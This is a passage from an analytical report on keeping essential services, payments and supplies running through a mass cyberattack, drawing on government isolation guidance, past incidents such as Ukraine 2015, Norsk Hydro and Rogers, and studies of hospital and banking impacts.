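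Economists have a general reason to expect this. In 1978 Charles Hulten proved that a small fall in one industry's productivity reduces national output by the size of the fall multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. If power companies' sales equal 2 per cent of GDP, a 10 per cent fall in their productivity should reduce GDP by about 0.2 per cent. Customers use up stocks, buy elsewhere or wait, and factories work extra shifts afterwards. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, for example, assumed that JLR would run at 120 per cent of its earlier output for three months.

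Hulten's result holds for small shocks, however. It would predict that a complete loss of electricity reduces output by about 2 per cent, but the real fall would be far larger because almost nothing works without power. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed in 2019 that losses can grow much faster than Hulten's result implies when a shock is large and businesses can't replace what they have lost.

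The queue for responders could turn many small shocks into large ones. Suppose a factory keeps three weeks' stock of a part, and an attack stops the only company that makes it. If the supplier recovers in two weeks, the factory loses no production. But if the supplier has to wait for responders and takes the average of 11 weeks to recover from the same damage, the factory stands idle for eight.

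## Running essential services cut off from networks

A power company or water works can wait for responders if it can keep its service running in the meantime. In October 2025 Australia asked the operators of its critical infrastructure to prepare to do this through a programme called CI Fortify. The American agency CISA launched its own version in May 2026, and on 28 July the two countries and several partners published joint technical guidance (CISA, 2026).

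### Three months alone

The Australian Signals Directorate said operators should aim to be able to isolate their vital systems from the internet and all other networks for three months while still delivering critical services. They should also be able to rebuild those systems completely.

Operators need the second aim because isolation does not remove an intruder. Malware already inside a plant can act on a timer. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA tells operators to assume that attackers will have some access to their operational technology in a conflict. That assumption seems reasonable after Volt Typhoon. Disconnecting does stop the intruder from sending new commands and lets staff rebuild without new break-ins from outside.

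Heidi Hutchison, an official at the Australian agency, explained the choice of three months in iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*. A company might manage without its billing system for a week or two, but three months would hurt, so managers have to work out which systems they need. Three months also gives them time to arrange something more lasting if the crisis continues. The figure is a planning target rather than a forecast, and most of the large recoveries on record restored core systems sooner. CISA asks for "weeks to months".

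Hutchison called full isolation "probably the last measure of resilience" and confirmed that it means "air gapping", or having no connection to other networks. CISA officials said their programme was not about traditional air gaps, according to CSO Online's *CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation* (2026). The disagreement is probably about the term "air gap", since a traditional air gap is permanent and both agencies want operators to disconnect only in an emergency.

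### Six steps before disconnecting

The joint guidance, led by the Australian Signals Directorate, sets out six steps. A hypothetical example is a company that supplies a city with water from two treatment works.

A water utility preparing to run without networks begins by listing the smallest set of systems that can keep safe water flowing. The pumps and chlorine controls belong on the list and billing does not, but some systems are harder to classify. Hutchison warned that vital systems may sit in the office network. For example, the program that calculates the chlorine dose might run on an office server.

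The company then identifies its critical customers, such as hospitals and military bases, and sets a target for serving them, perhaps in litres per day. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, noted that a power company can supply one customer ahead of another, but that water systems aren't designed that way. The water company may have to supply a whole district to keep water running to one hospital, so its minimum service could be much larger than the hospital's needs.

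In the third step, the company groups its machines by how important and how exposed to attack they are. The chlorine controllers should not share a group with, say, a pressure sensor that reports by mobile phone from an unlocked roadside cabinet.

Next it maps every connection to the vital systems, including equipment makers' remote access, cloud services and links to other utilities. It records who owns each connection, what information passes through it and how long the plant can do without it.

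The fifth step, building separation points, is usually the most expensive. Physical separation means the vital systems share no switches, routers or computers with office systems. A cheaper method divides shared equipment into "virtual" networks by changing its settings. The agencies accept this only as a temporary measure, because an intruder who controls the equipment can change the settings back.

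Finally, the company writes an isolation plan, keeps a printed copy and tests the plan regularly. The agencies recommend testing all vital systems together. Suppose both treatment works check logins with an office server, and each can use the other's connection if it loses its own. Disconnecting one works at a time would not reveal a problem, because staff there could still log in through the other's connection. Nobody could log in at either works if both were disconnected at once.

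### Disconnecting in stages

Full isolation stops a lot of useful work, so the agencies suggest disconnecting in stages as the danger grows. Their example is a fictitious electricity transmission company. The table's last column gives examples of the extra work each stage might create.

| Stage | What the company disconnects | What staff might do instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access to the control systems for people working from home | Engineers drive to the site |
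| 2 | Remote access from elsewhere on the company's premises | Engineers walk to the control room |
| 3 | All links between the control systems and other company systems | Clerks copy meter readings and work orders by hand |
| 4 | Less important links to other grid companies | Operators exchange figures by telephone |
| 5 | Everything else, including the link to the organisation that balances the whole grid | Operators take instructions by telephone or radio |

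The first two stages cost little and close the routes that intruders with stolen passwords often use. The fifth stage is the most disruptive because electricity supply has to match demand from second to second, and people coordinating by telephone can't adjust it as quickly as computers can.

The company should decide in advance what will trigger each stage. The reasoning for switching off a suspect machine also applies here. Suppose an attack would do $50 million of harm, stage 1 costs $5,000 a day and stage 3 costs $100,000 a day. Stage 1 is worthwhile if it reduces the daily chance of the attack by more than 1 in 10,000, and stage 3 if it reduces it by more than 1 in 500. An official warning about attacks on similar companies might be enough to justify stage 1.

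A staged plan depends on some warning, however. NotPetya did most of its damage to Maersk in seven minutes, which would have left little time to decide on even the first stage. A company with such a plan therefore needs someone on duty at all hours with the authority to go straight to stage 5.

### Dependencies that break isolation

A plant that appears separate can still fail after disconnection because it relied on a shared service nobody had noticed. The joint guidance lists the usual shared services.

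| Shared service | What can go wrong in isolation | Local substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Identity system | Staff cannot log in to control screens | A separate identity system for the plant |
| Name and address services | Machines cannot find one another | A local server |
| Digital certificates | Machines stop trusting one another when certificates expire | A local issuer |
| Time signals | Clocks drift apart | A clock inside the plant |
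| Storage and host computers | Control programs lose their data or stop | Equipment that only the plant uses |
| Backup and document systems | Technicians lack the settings and drawings they need for repairs | Copies on site |

Some of these failures come at once and others take weeks, so a test that lasts one afternoon will miss several. For example, an ordinary computer clock may gain or lose about 20 seconds in every million, or 1.7 seconds a day. If one clock runs fast and another slow at that rate, they will be five minutes apart after about 87 days. Active Directory normally refuses logins when two machines' clocks differ by more than that, so staff could lose access. Engineers investigating faults in an electricity grid compare records from different substations to within about a thousandth of a second, and a clock drifting at the same rate is out by that much after 50 seconds.

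Telephone companies are harder to replace. An outage on 8 July 2026 at Telstra, Australia's largest telephone company, interrupted emergency calls, card payments and regional trains in the state of Victoria, iTnews reported. Under the joint guidance, operators should treat any telephone company link as untrusted and possibly hostile, and encrypt it with separate devices instead of relying on the encryption built into industrial equipment. Encryption stops an intruder at the telephone company from reading or changing commands, but operators also need another way to communicate, such as their own radio, in case the link fails.

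### What isolation makes worse

An isolated plant can't download patches. At November's rate, the CVE catalogue would gain more than 50,000 flaws in three months. Only a few would affect any one plant, but staff would have to find and fix those before reconnecting. Outside security firms also can no longer monitor the plant's network and warn staff of suspicious activity.

People still have to move files in and out of isolated systems, usually on USB sticks, which become the main remaining route for malware. Operators often have a machine that scans each stick first, but isolation may also cut that machine off from updates, and then it won't recognise the newest malware.

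A data diode, a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction, avoids some of this. A waterworks could use one to send pressure readings to its head office without letting anyone send commands back. But many programs expect a reply before they send the next message, and may fail when the diode blocks it. The agencies advise operators to get expert help before relying on one.

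Isolation can also end by accident. A technician who plugs in a phone to look up a manual may connect the plant to the internet without realising it. Staff therefore have to keep testing whether anything outside can reach the vital systems.

### The British and Canadian versions

Canada launched its programme, CIREN, on 17 April 2026. In the *Critical Infrastructure Resilience and Escalated Threat Navigation initiative*, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also tells operators to prepare for up to three months of isolation, as a last resort, and to decide for themselves what would trigger it. The initiative covers how a service deteriorates in more detail than the Australian programme does. Operators should work out how long they can continue, how the risk of failure rises over time, and which shortage of people, power, fuel, water or supplies would stop them. The centre warns against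 protecting one site in a way that harms others. For example, a power company that disconnects early may leave its neighbours without data they need.

Britain's approach is more selective. The NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, written with agencies from six other countries and published in 2026, describes three ways to isolate a site. An operator whose machines can all reach one another has little choice but to cut every outside connection. An operator with better internal barriers can cut only the affected service, such as remote access for a supplier that has been hacked. An operator with data diodes, which let data flow only one way, can keep those links running and cut the rest.

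The NCSC accepts that some data must keep flowing if losing it would be dangerous or cause national harm. The joint guidance also allows for sites that cannot disconnect completely, but its end state is total isolation of the most vital systems. The British approach suits an electricity grid, whose parts have to stay in balance, though each exemption leaves a connection that someone has to guard. The NCSC suggests checking that incoming data stays within expected values, which would catch a wildly false reading but not one that is slightly wrong and still plausible.

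The NCSC also asks operators to consider isolation before they add a connection. The business case for each new link should record whether the plant will come to depend on it and whether staff could work without it. Considering isolation at this stage costs much less than removing the dependence later.

### Working by hand in Ukraine and Norway

The clearest test of manual operation in a power grid came on 23 December 2015, when Russian hackers attacked three regional electricity companies in western and central Ukraine. Operators watched their cursors move as the hackers, who had been inside the companies' networks for months, opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The hackers also wiped computers and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage.

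Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. But the intruders had overwritten the firmware in the devices that passed commands to 16 of the substations, so workers still had to operate the breakers there by hand more than two months later.

Ukraine's success depended on equipment that still worked by hand and crews who knew how to operate it. iTnews points out that the engineers improvised without a rehearsed plan. They restored a fairly simple local network while the rest of the national grid kept running. The case therefore shows that manual switching can work for weeks at some substations, but not that a country could run its whole grid this way.

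When attackers struck Polish wind and solar farms in December 2025, the farms lost remote control but kept generating electricity, according to Industrial News' *NCSC urges CNI to plan cyber response*. Machines that can run on local controls may need no manual operation until something needs adjusting.

On 19 March 2019, ransomware called LockerGoga spread through the network of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, and affected 22,000 computers in 40 countries. The company refused to pay, disconnected its plants and told staff to work with pen and paper. The BBC reported that some long-retired workers came back to help run production lines the old way.

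The attack's effect on production varied by type of work. The smelters make the same metal every day, and workers can run a furnace by watching it, so they carried on almost normally with more manual work. The division that shapes aluminium for individual customers was back to 70 to 80 per cent of its usual output after a week, except for its building products unit, which had almost stopped. Workers can't cut a window frame without the customer's measurements, so printed copies of the current orders would probably have helped this division more than extra staff. The attack had cost about £45 million by that summer, according to the BBC.

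### Hospitals on paper

Researchers have measured the harm from working without computers most carefully in hospitals. According to SecureWorld (2024), doctors may not know which medicines a patient takes or is allergic to, someone has to carry laboratory results by hand, nurses can't monitor patients from a distance, and ambulances go to hospitals further away.

Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, estimated how many more patients die when ransomware hits a hospital. They linked a database of ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Hospitals with weak computer security may also give worse care, so comparing victims with all other hospitals could mislead. They therefore compared victims with hospitals attacked at least five weeks later, and measured how each group changed from the week before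 the first group's attacks.

Neprash and colleagues found that the number of hospital patients fell by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths rose by 34 to 38 per cent. Comparing only these patients matters because a hospital that turns ambulances away then admits a different mix of people.

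About three in 100 Medicare patients in hospital normally die, and an earlier version of the study found that this rose to about four during an attack. Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that dying in hospital was still "a really unlikely event". The study covers only Medicare patients, and it can't separate the effect of paper records from that of missing scans or tired staff. It measures what happened when hospitals lost their computers without warning, so a hospital that had practised working without them might do better.

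The evidence from WannaCry, the 2017 cyberattack that hit England's health service, is mixed. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared hospital activity that week with a baseline. Infected hospitals admitted about 6 per cent fewer patients a day, but the researchers found no rise in deaths in emergency departments. Emergency department deaths are a crude measure of harm, since most people who die in hospital die on a ward.

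Another English study, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, found that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a mortality index about 7 points higher in 2017. Such indexes usually set the average at 100, so the difference is roughly 7 per cent over the whole year. One bad week could account for that only if deaths that week rose to more than four times their normal number, which someone would surely have noticed. More likely, the affected hospitals already had higher mortality for other reasons. The American study's comparison hospitals were chosen to avoid this kind of error.

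Patients at neighbouring hospitals may suffer too. A study by Pham and colleagues, described in the review *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, looked at people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital and who were taken by ambulance to hospitals near one under attack. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 per cent to 4.5 per cent. The lower figure would fit one survivor among 22 patients, so the study was probably small and the true fall could be much smaller. But crowding is a plausible cause, and it would be worse in a mass attack. The fifth of patients who can go elsewhere when one hospital loses its computers would have nowhere to go if every hospital in the city were hit.

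### What runs out first

Accuracy usually suffers first, within hours. A worker who copies 500 readings a day and gets 1 per cent wrong makes five errors a day, or 450 in three months. Many will be harmless, but nobody will know which, and the computers that would normally reject impossible values are off. A second person can check the most dangerous figures, such as drug or chlorine doses, but this takes more staff.

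Staff run short within days or weeks. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a post day and night takes 4.2 people who each work 40 hours. Staffing Ukraine's 16 damaged substations this way would have taken 67 people, before allowing for illness or holidays. Working 60-hour weeks would cut that to 45, which people can do for a while but not safely for three months. Travelling crews can cover more sites with fewer people, but customers then wait longer after each fault.

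Staff also need the right skills, and someone who joined a water works after it was automated may never have set a valve by hand. The NCSC adds that few people still understand obsolete industrial equipment, which makes repairs slower. Norsk Hydro could call back its pensioners in 2019, but fewer people with their experience remain each year, so companies need to record what they know and have them train younger staff. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, calls training for manual or disconnected work "a must" in its *5 Steps to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for a Cyber War* (2025).

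Fuel matters most if the public power supply also fails. A generator with a three-day tank would need about 30 tankfuls in three months, while many other organisations needed the same lorries. If the power stays on, a waterworks might run out of treatment chemicals first. A plant that keeps 30 days' stock would need two more deliveries to last 90 days, and it might have to order them by telephone from a supplier whose own computers were down.

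Spare parts tend to run out later and less predictably than other supplies. An ordinary plant may replace only a few controllers a year, but an attack can destroy dozens at once, as the firmware attack in Ukraine did. The Canadian centre advises operators to identify parts that take a long time to make or come from a single supplier, and to keep extras. An operator that stocks only enough for normal wear may run out of parts before anything else.

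### Whether operators can do it

Cost is the most common objection. Richard Forno, a cybersecurity academic in Maryland, told CSO Online that the plan requires "a ton of resources on hot standby" and that many companies will not pay for it. Hutchison acknowledged that operators would have to invest, and said the Australian agency had published the guidance now so that operators could include the work in their multi-year investment plans. Adding a separate switch while a plant is already replacing its network costs far less than rebuilding the network just for this purpose. The preparation also helps in storms and ordinary equipment failures. These are fair replies for an operator with several years to prepare, but AI-driven attacks may come sooner.

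James Winebrenner, who runs the network security company Elisity, said operators can't plan to work without outside companies until they can list those companies, and "most operators can't". He has a commercial interest in this view because Elisity sells tools for separating networks, but America's federal agencies had the same difficulty with their inventories before Y2K.

The agencies concede that companies with hundreds of scattered sites may not be able to isolate each one completely. A pipeline or grid company can instead connect its sites with dedicated optical fibres and isolate them as a group. A company that has to rent its links can encrypt them and strengthen the boundary around each site. This gives weaker protection, but the company can still reduce the danger by making each site able to run on local controls.

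Dependence on the cloud is harder to work around, because the operator may not own a copy of the software it needs. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, tells clients to plan for weeks or months in which cloud tools, remote monitoring and suppliers' support may all be unavailable. Some programs also stop if they can't contact the maker's licensing server. CISA wants equipment makers to remove such barriers, but an operator has little influence over a large supplier after buying its product. The operator can ask for an offline licence and a local version when it next signs a contract.

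There appears to be no public count of operators that can meet the three-month aim. The Australian Signals Directorate, which is not a regulator and can't force operators to try, said in 2025 that they "may initially struggle" to isolate their systems completely. CISA had begun its first few pilot assessments by May 2026, but its regional offices, which are meant to do much of this work, had lost many staff. The government had approved 329 new hires across the agency. Alger (2026) has since reported in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* that the agency will roll back services that support critical infrastructure. Even an operator's own managers can only guess how long it could keep running in isolation until they test it by disconnecting all its vital systems for several weeks.

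## Keeping payments and basic supplies moving

A waterworks that can run on its own for three months still has to pay for chlorine, and its staff still have to buy food. Most of these payments now pass through several companies' networks, so shops could have trouble selling groceries even if the country's pumps and power stations kept running.

### A card payment from the till to the central bank

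When a customer buys €40 of groceries by card, a request for approval passes through two companies to the customer's bank, and the bank's approval returns by the same route. No money moves until later, when a clearing system adds up what the banks owe one another and they pay the totals from their accounts at the central bank. This payment between banks is called settlement.

| Stage | Connection it needs | How long it can wait |
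|---|---|---|
| Terminal asks the shop's payment company | The shop's internet or mobile link | Seconds |
| Payment company asks a card network, such as Visa | Data lines between the two | Seconds |
| Card network asks the customer's bank | Data lines to every bank | Seconds |
| Clearing system adds up what the banks owe | File transfers | Hours |
| Banks settle through the central bank | Links to the central bank's system | Hours to a day |
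| Shop's bank credits the shop | The bank's own systems | Days, if the shop has cash to spare |

If any of the first three connections fails, the customer leaves without the groceries. In June 2026, a power failure at the payment company Worldpay stopped card payments in British pubs and shops during an England football match. Customers headed for cash machines, according to *Worldpay outage leaves pubs and shops scrambling for cash during England match* (Ingham, 2026).

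On 15 August a scheduled update stopped Mastercard payments across Australia for about 90 minutes, according to Information Age's *System update triggers major Mastercard outage*. Michael West Media's *Mastercard payments declined due to 'global' issue* (2026) reported that one bank told customers to get around the outage by inserting their cards and choosing "savings", which sent the payment over eftpos, a separate Australian network.

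A failure in settlement is much less visible. On 27 January 2026 a fault at Australia's central bank stopped some banks from exchanging payment files from about 10:30 a.m. to 5:20 p.m. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Statement Technology Outage*, instant payments continued, but about 500 property sales missed that day's deadline, even after the central bank extended it to 10:45 p.m. Banks normally settle card and other small payments in several runs a day, so a delay of a few hours usually means those payments settle in a later run.

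In November 2026, customers of at least five large banks in the United States had trouble reaching their accounts online, according to PYMNTS's *Customers Report Problems Accessing Online Accounts at Major Banks* (2026).

### What failed in Canada and Spain

On 8 July 2022 Rogers, one of Canada's largest telephone companies, lost its whole network for about 26 hours, cutting off more than 12 million customers. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the Canadian regulator, traced the failure to a filter that staff had deleted during an upgrade. Without it, a flood of routing data crashed the central routers within minutes. Rogers had first rated the upgrade as high risk, but its software lowered the rating after the early stages went well, so nobody had to test this change in a laboratory.

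Rogers engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause of the network failure. They normally reached the routers over the same network, and their phones ran on it too, so the company had to send them SIM cards from its competitors.

The failure also took down Interac, which runs Canada's debit card network and a popular service for sending money. Interac would normally have handled nearly 25 million transactions that day (Interac, 2023). It had backup lines, but these also depended on Rogers. Interac decided at once to add a second telephone company and finished the work in June 2023. Although it had every reason to hurry, the work took 11 months, which is longer than the defenders' lead over open-weight models.

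Access Credit Union's *Nationwide Rogers network outage impacting banking services* listed bill payments and cheque processing among the affected services. Rogers customers also stopped receiving the text-message codes they needed to log in to their accounts. Many bank customers couldn't pay, but the banks could still settle with one another. Central 1, which processes payments for credit unions, said in its notice *Rogers Communications Network Outage* that its settlement files would be on time.

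The Iberian Peninsula lost electricity at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. Cremades, Esandi and Pérez (2025) found in *The Impact of the 28 April 2025 Blackout on Spain's Payment Systems* that clearing and settlement kept working. But card spending from noon to midnight was €340 million, 55 per cent less than the €757 million spent on a similar Monday. CaixaBank Research estimated that household spending fell by 34 per cent over the whole day, including the normal morning before the blackout.

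Many small shops closed because they had no working tills or scales, and their card payments fell by more than 80 per cent at the worst moments. Large shops did better because more of them had generators and could accept cards offline. Flat batteries in card terminals were not the main problem, because a terminal lasts about 24 hours in ordinary use. In some areas phones and internet returned two hours after electricity.

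Both outages were accidents that ended within about a day. Nobody had to wonder whether the payment systems were safe to switch back on, and Spain's banks could rely on a euro settlement system whose computers were in Italy and Germany. A mass attack might remove both advantages.

### Cash

People can pay in cash without a network, but they usually get the cash from a machine that needs one. Cremades and colleagues estimate that fewer than 4 per cent of Spain's cash machines had backup power during the country's blackout, and even those had to connect to the bank before paying out. According to the Banco de España's *How do we pay when the power goes out?*, the machines that still worked ran out of banknotes, while others shut down with money inside. Withdrawals more than doubled the next day, and banks and security firms had to restock machines on a massive scale.

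Cash machines hold enough for an ordinary week, but not for a rush. Suppose a town has 15 machines with €100,000 in each. If its 30,000 adults each try to withdraw €100, the machines will run out after serving half of them. Banknotes will pile up in the shops, which need guards and vans to return them to the bank. Shops can instead put the notes back into circulation by paying out cash to customers, but only if they can check that the customer has the money in their account.

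Fewer people use cash each year, which makes the vans and counting centres that move and process it harder to pay for. Australia's Cash Distribution Framework Act took effect in August 2026. It lets the authorities step in if the companies that distribute cash can't resolve a crisis themselves, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Payments System Board Update* (2026).

Households can prepare by withdrawing cash. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, suggests about SEK 1,000 (roughly €90) per adult in mixed denominations. The Dutch central bank has suggested €70 per adult and €30 per child since May 2025. These amounts would cover a few days of food but not rent.

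### Cards without a connection

A chip card can also work offline. The terminal confirms that the card is genuine, the chip checks the PIN, and the terminal stores the payment until the connection returns. The customer's bank must have programmed the chip to allow offline payments up to a maximum amount.

When a shop takes a card payment offline, the bank can't check the balance or block a stolen card, so someone may lose money. The customer's bank usually bears the loss if the card's chip approved the payment within its limits, but the shop usually bears it if it stored the payment to seek approval later. Few small shops will take that risk without a clear rule on who bears the loss.

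The losses would probably be small compared with the sales. If a million people each spent SEK 2,000 offline and 1 per cent of the money never arrived, the losses would be SEK 20 million, on SEK 2 billion of food and medicine that shops might otherwise not have sold.

Sweden has the most detailed written arrangements for offline payments. Since 1 July 2026, under an agreement reached in October 2025, people have had more scope to buy essential goods offline during disruptions of up to seven days. They need a physical card and its PIN, according to the Riksbank's *Offline payments*. The Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* gives the amount as SEK 2,000, in line with a €200 standard elsewhere in Europe. Each bank also agrees a cumulative limit with the Riksbank, so a family could use up its allowance before a seven-day disruption ends.

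Some cards and shops may not have been ready on the launch date, because banks have their own timetables for replacing or updating old cards, and the companies that serve shops promised only to "strive to" make the changes. Swish, the mobile payment service that many Swedes use, still needs a connection. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) calls an offline version a priority, but the Riksbank and the banks were still investigating how to build one.

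The scheme also does not cover a long outage. Kyivstar, the Ukrainian mobile operator, took eight days to restore its main services after a cyberattack in 2023, one day longer than the Swedish limit of seven days. Offline payments are stored on the shop's terminal, so if malware wipes the terminal before it reconnects, the shop loses the record of what customers owe unless it kept paper receipts.

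A similar scheme, apparently Iceland's, also began in July 2026 (RegAlert, 2026). Cardholders there must first make one ordinary purchase with the chip and PIN to update the card. People who always pay by phone may discover during an outage that their card was never updated. Denmark and Norway already had similar arrangements, or were close to having them, in March 2025, according to NoCash's *Sweden's Riksbank works on offline payments in contingency planning for war outbreak* (2025).

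The euro area is further behind, though practice varies. Cremades and colleagues report progress in Estonia, but in Spain mainly some large retailers accept cards offline. Extending this to every shop would require banks and regulators to agree on when the rules apply and who bears the losses. The Banco de España is coordinating talks on this. The European Central Bank (ECB) also plans a digital euro that could pass between two nearby devices without a network. In October 2025 it said it aimed to be ready to issue one in 2029, if the EU adopted the necessary law in 2026. That is well after officials expect dangerous open-weight models to appear.

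### Cheques, vouchers and credit

A strike closed most of Ireland's banks for six and a half months, from May to November 1970, but people kept paying with cheques that nobody could clear. Shopkeepers and publicans accepted them from customers they knew, then used them to pay their own bills. Most of the cheques proved good when the banks reopened.

The Irish could do this because they already had chequebooks and much of their trade was local. Several European countries have since abolished cheques, and a supermarket cashier doesn't know which customers are reliable. Cheques only postpone the need for computers, as the Canadian credit union found when it couldn't process them.

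Governments can issue paper vouchers for food, which shops accept and the government reimburses later. This requires a printed list of the people entitled to vouchers, paper that is hard to forge, and shops that already know the rules. American shops can use paper vouchers when the card system for food benefits fails, but they normally have to telephone for approval first.

Selling on credit is the simplest option, but each business has to be able to wait for its money. Suppose a village shop pays its wholesaler €40,000 a week. If its customers pay nothing for three weeks, the shop will owe the wholesaler €120,000. The wholesaler may be willing to wait if its own suppliers are. The government could reassure everyone in the chain by guaranteeing these debts, but it would have to arrange the guarantee before the shop is forced to close.

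### When the balances may be wrong

All these fallbacks assume that the bank will eventually know how much money each customer has. That might not be true if an intruder spent weeks changing balances, because the bank's backups would hold false figures too.

American banks set up a programme called Sheltered Harbor after a series of cyberattack exercises in 2015. Each night a member bank copies its customers' account data, in a standard format, into an encrypted vault. According to the American Bankers Association's *Sheltered Harbor*, nobody can alter the copy, and the vault is completely separate from the bank's other systems, including its backups. A bank uses the vault only when everything else has failed. It is meant to let customers see their balances and draw money against them, according to Cohesity's *Sheltered Harbor Veritas Alta Recovery Vault accelerates cyber recovery*.

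The copy may be up to a day old and, like any backup, it is only as accurate as the records that went into it. A bank that keeps many nights' copies can go back to a date before the intrusion and work forward, using the rule

new balance = old balance + money in − money out.

Suppose the last trusted copy of a bank's records shows that a customer had €1,000. Since then, the employer's bank has recorded €600 in wages, the card network has recorded €150 in purchases, and a cash machine has paid out €50. The balance should be €1,400. If the bank's system shows €1,900, someone has to explain the extra €500.

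This process, called reconciliation, works best when a second organisation has its own record. Transfers between two customers of the same bank often leave no record outside the bank, so an intruder could hide false entries among them. To check these transfers, the bank would have to ask the customers, some of whom would have a reason to lie.

While a bank checks its records, it must decide whether to close or keep paying on the last trusted balances. A bank with a million customers that needs five days for the check, and lets each customer spend up to €50 a day, would pay out at most €250 million. If 2 per cent of that went to people who didn't have the money, and the bank recovered none of it, it would lose €5 million. Closing would avoid this loss but leave a million people without access to their accounts for five days. If only a tenth of them had no cash and no card from another bank,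 100,000 people would be unable to buy food.

Small, capped payments therefore look worthwhile even when many balances are doubtful. Large payments are riskier, because a single false balance could lead a bank to send €20 million to another bank in a transfer that is legally final. A sensible bank would hold large payments until it had confirmed them with the customer by telephone. If the intruder still controls the computers that send payments, even small payments should stop until the bank can run the vault's data on clean machines.

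### When one large bank cannot pay

Closing a large bank also affects the others. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tested this in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* using 2018 records of transfers over Fedwire, the system American banks use for large payments. They assumed that one of the five most active banks became a "liquidity black hole", able to receive money for a day but not send any. They also assumed that every other bank still made the payments it had actually made that day.

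They then worked out how much money each bank would have had left in its account at the Federal Reserve. They counted a bank as impaired if the amount fell below

its 30-day average − 2 × the standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how much its balance usually varies. For example, a bank that averages $10 billion with a standard deviation of $1 billion has a threshold of $8 billion. If it would normally have ended the day with $10 billion, but $3 billion from the attacked bank never arrives, it ends with $7 billion and counts as impaired.

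Only about 6 per cent of institutions fell below their thresholds, but they included some very large ones. In the 2021 revision of the study, an average of 38 per cent of the rest of the banking system, weighted by assets, was impaired. The final version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), lowered the figure to 31 per cent. An impaired bank in this sense has much less cash than usual but may still be able to pay.

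The effects grow if other banks respond by holding on to their money, or if the attack lasts. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) repeated the exercise for 2020 in *When It Rains, It Pours* and found that the other banks' shortfall would rise from $160 billion after one day to about $1.5 trillion after five. The first-day impact would have been about 50 per cent greater during the market panic of February and March 2020 than in the rest of the year, so an attacker could do more harm by waiting for such a panic.

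A real attack was much milder. Kotidis and Schreft (2023), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System*, studied an attack that took an unnamed company offline for several days. The company sent payments for many American banks. On the first day, those banks sent 46 per cent less money over Fedwire than they otherwise would have, judging by unaffected banks. Yet the attack disrupted only 0.32 per cent of all Fedwire payments, and would have disrupted 0.7 per cent if the banks had not switched to slower manual methods.

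The switch was clumsy, since staff needed prior authorisation and had to prove who they were. The Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening, which helped the banks catch up, and lent to smaller banks that ran short. The New York study leaves out such help, so its figures are closer to a worst case for a single day.

But the real attack missed the largest banks, which connect to Fedwire directly. Ten banks send 60 per cent of Fedwire payments. The central bank can also lend easily when it trusts the borrower's books. If the balances were in doubt, it would have to lend without knowing which banks could repay. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that such an attack might require a bank holiday, in which banks close while they repair their records. A holiday for every bank would stop the losses from spreading, but then only people with cash could buy anything.

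### Wages and benefits

Employers usually pay wages by sending their bank a file of names and amounts. In Australia, most banks exchange these files directly, but some send them through part of the system that failed in January 2026, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia (2026).

If the payroll software fails but the bank still works, the employer can ask the bank to repeat last month's file. Many American employers did something similar after ransomware disabled the payroll company Kronos in December 2021. If 50 of a firm's 1,000 employees have joined, left or changed their hours, the firm still pays the other 950 correctly and sorts out the 50 later. Benefit offices could do the same with pensions and other regular payments, but people who lost their jobs last week would not be in the old file and would need a local office that can pay them in cash or vouchers.

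### Food and fuel

Supermarkets hold little stock because frequent deliveries are cheaper than storage. A typical shop has perhaps a few days of fresh food and a week or two of packaged food. If it has three days' supply of bread and everyone buys twice as much as usual, the bread lasts a day and a half.

Shops rely on computers to restock their shelves. The tills record each sale, a stock program orders replacements, and the warehouse's system lists what to load on each lorry. In June 2025 a cyberattack on United Natural Foods, the main supplier of the American chain Whole Foods, forced it to shut down its ordering systems. Some shelves emptied although the warehouses still had food, and the company took about three weeks to restore its core systems. A wholesaler can prepare by printing each shop's usual order every week. If the systems fail, it can keep delivering that order and let shop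 managers correct it by telephone.

Some countries also keep food reserves. Switzerland requires companies to store three to four months' supply of staples such as sugar and rice, and Finland holds at least six months of grain. These reserves help if imports stop, but countries still need mills and bakeries to turn the grain into food, and lorries to deliver it.

Fuel has the same weakness. Members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports, but a filling station may have only a few days' sales in its tanks. When Colonial Pipeline stopped for five days in 2021, thousands of American stations ran out of fuel, partly because drivers rushed to fill up. Stations also need electricity for their pumps and a way to take payment. Governments can choose in advance which stations will have generators and serve ambulances and food lorries first.

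Official advice asks households to prepare for a shorter period than most of the recoveries from destructive malware took. In March 2025 the European Commission urged people to keep supplies for at least 72 hours. Sweden asks for a week's supplies, including about three litres of water per adult per day, or 84 litres for a household of four adults. The Riksbank also recommends that people have payment cards from different networks and keep the physical cards and PINs to hand.

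Stocking up during a crisis empties the shelves for everyone else, but doing it gradually beforehand puts little strain on the shops. Poorer households may not be able to afford a week's extra food, so they would depend most on the shops staying open.

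## What resilience exercises have shown

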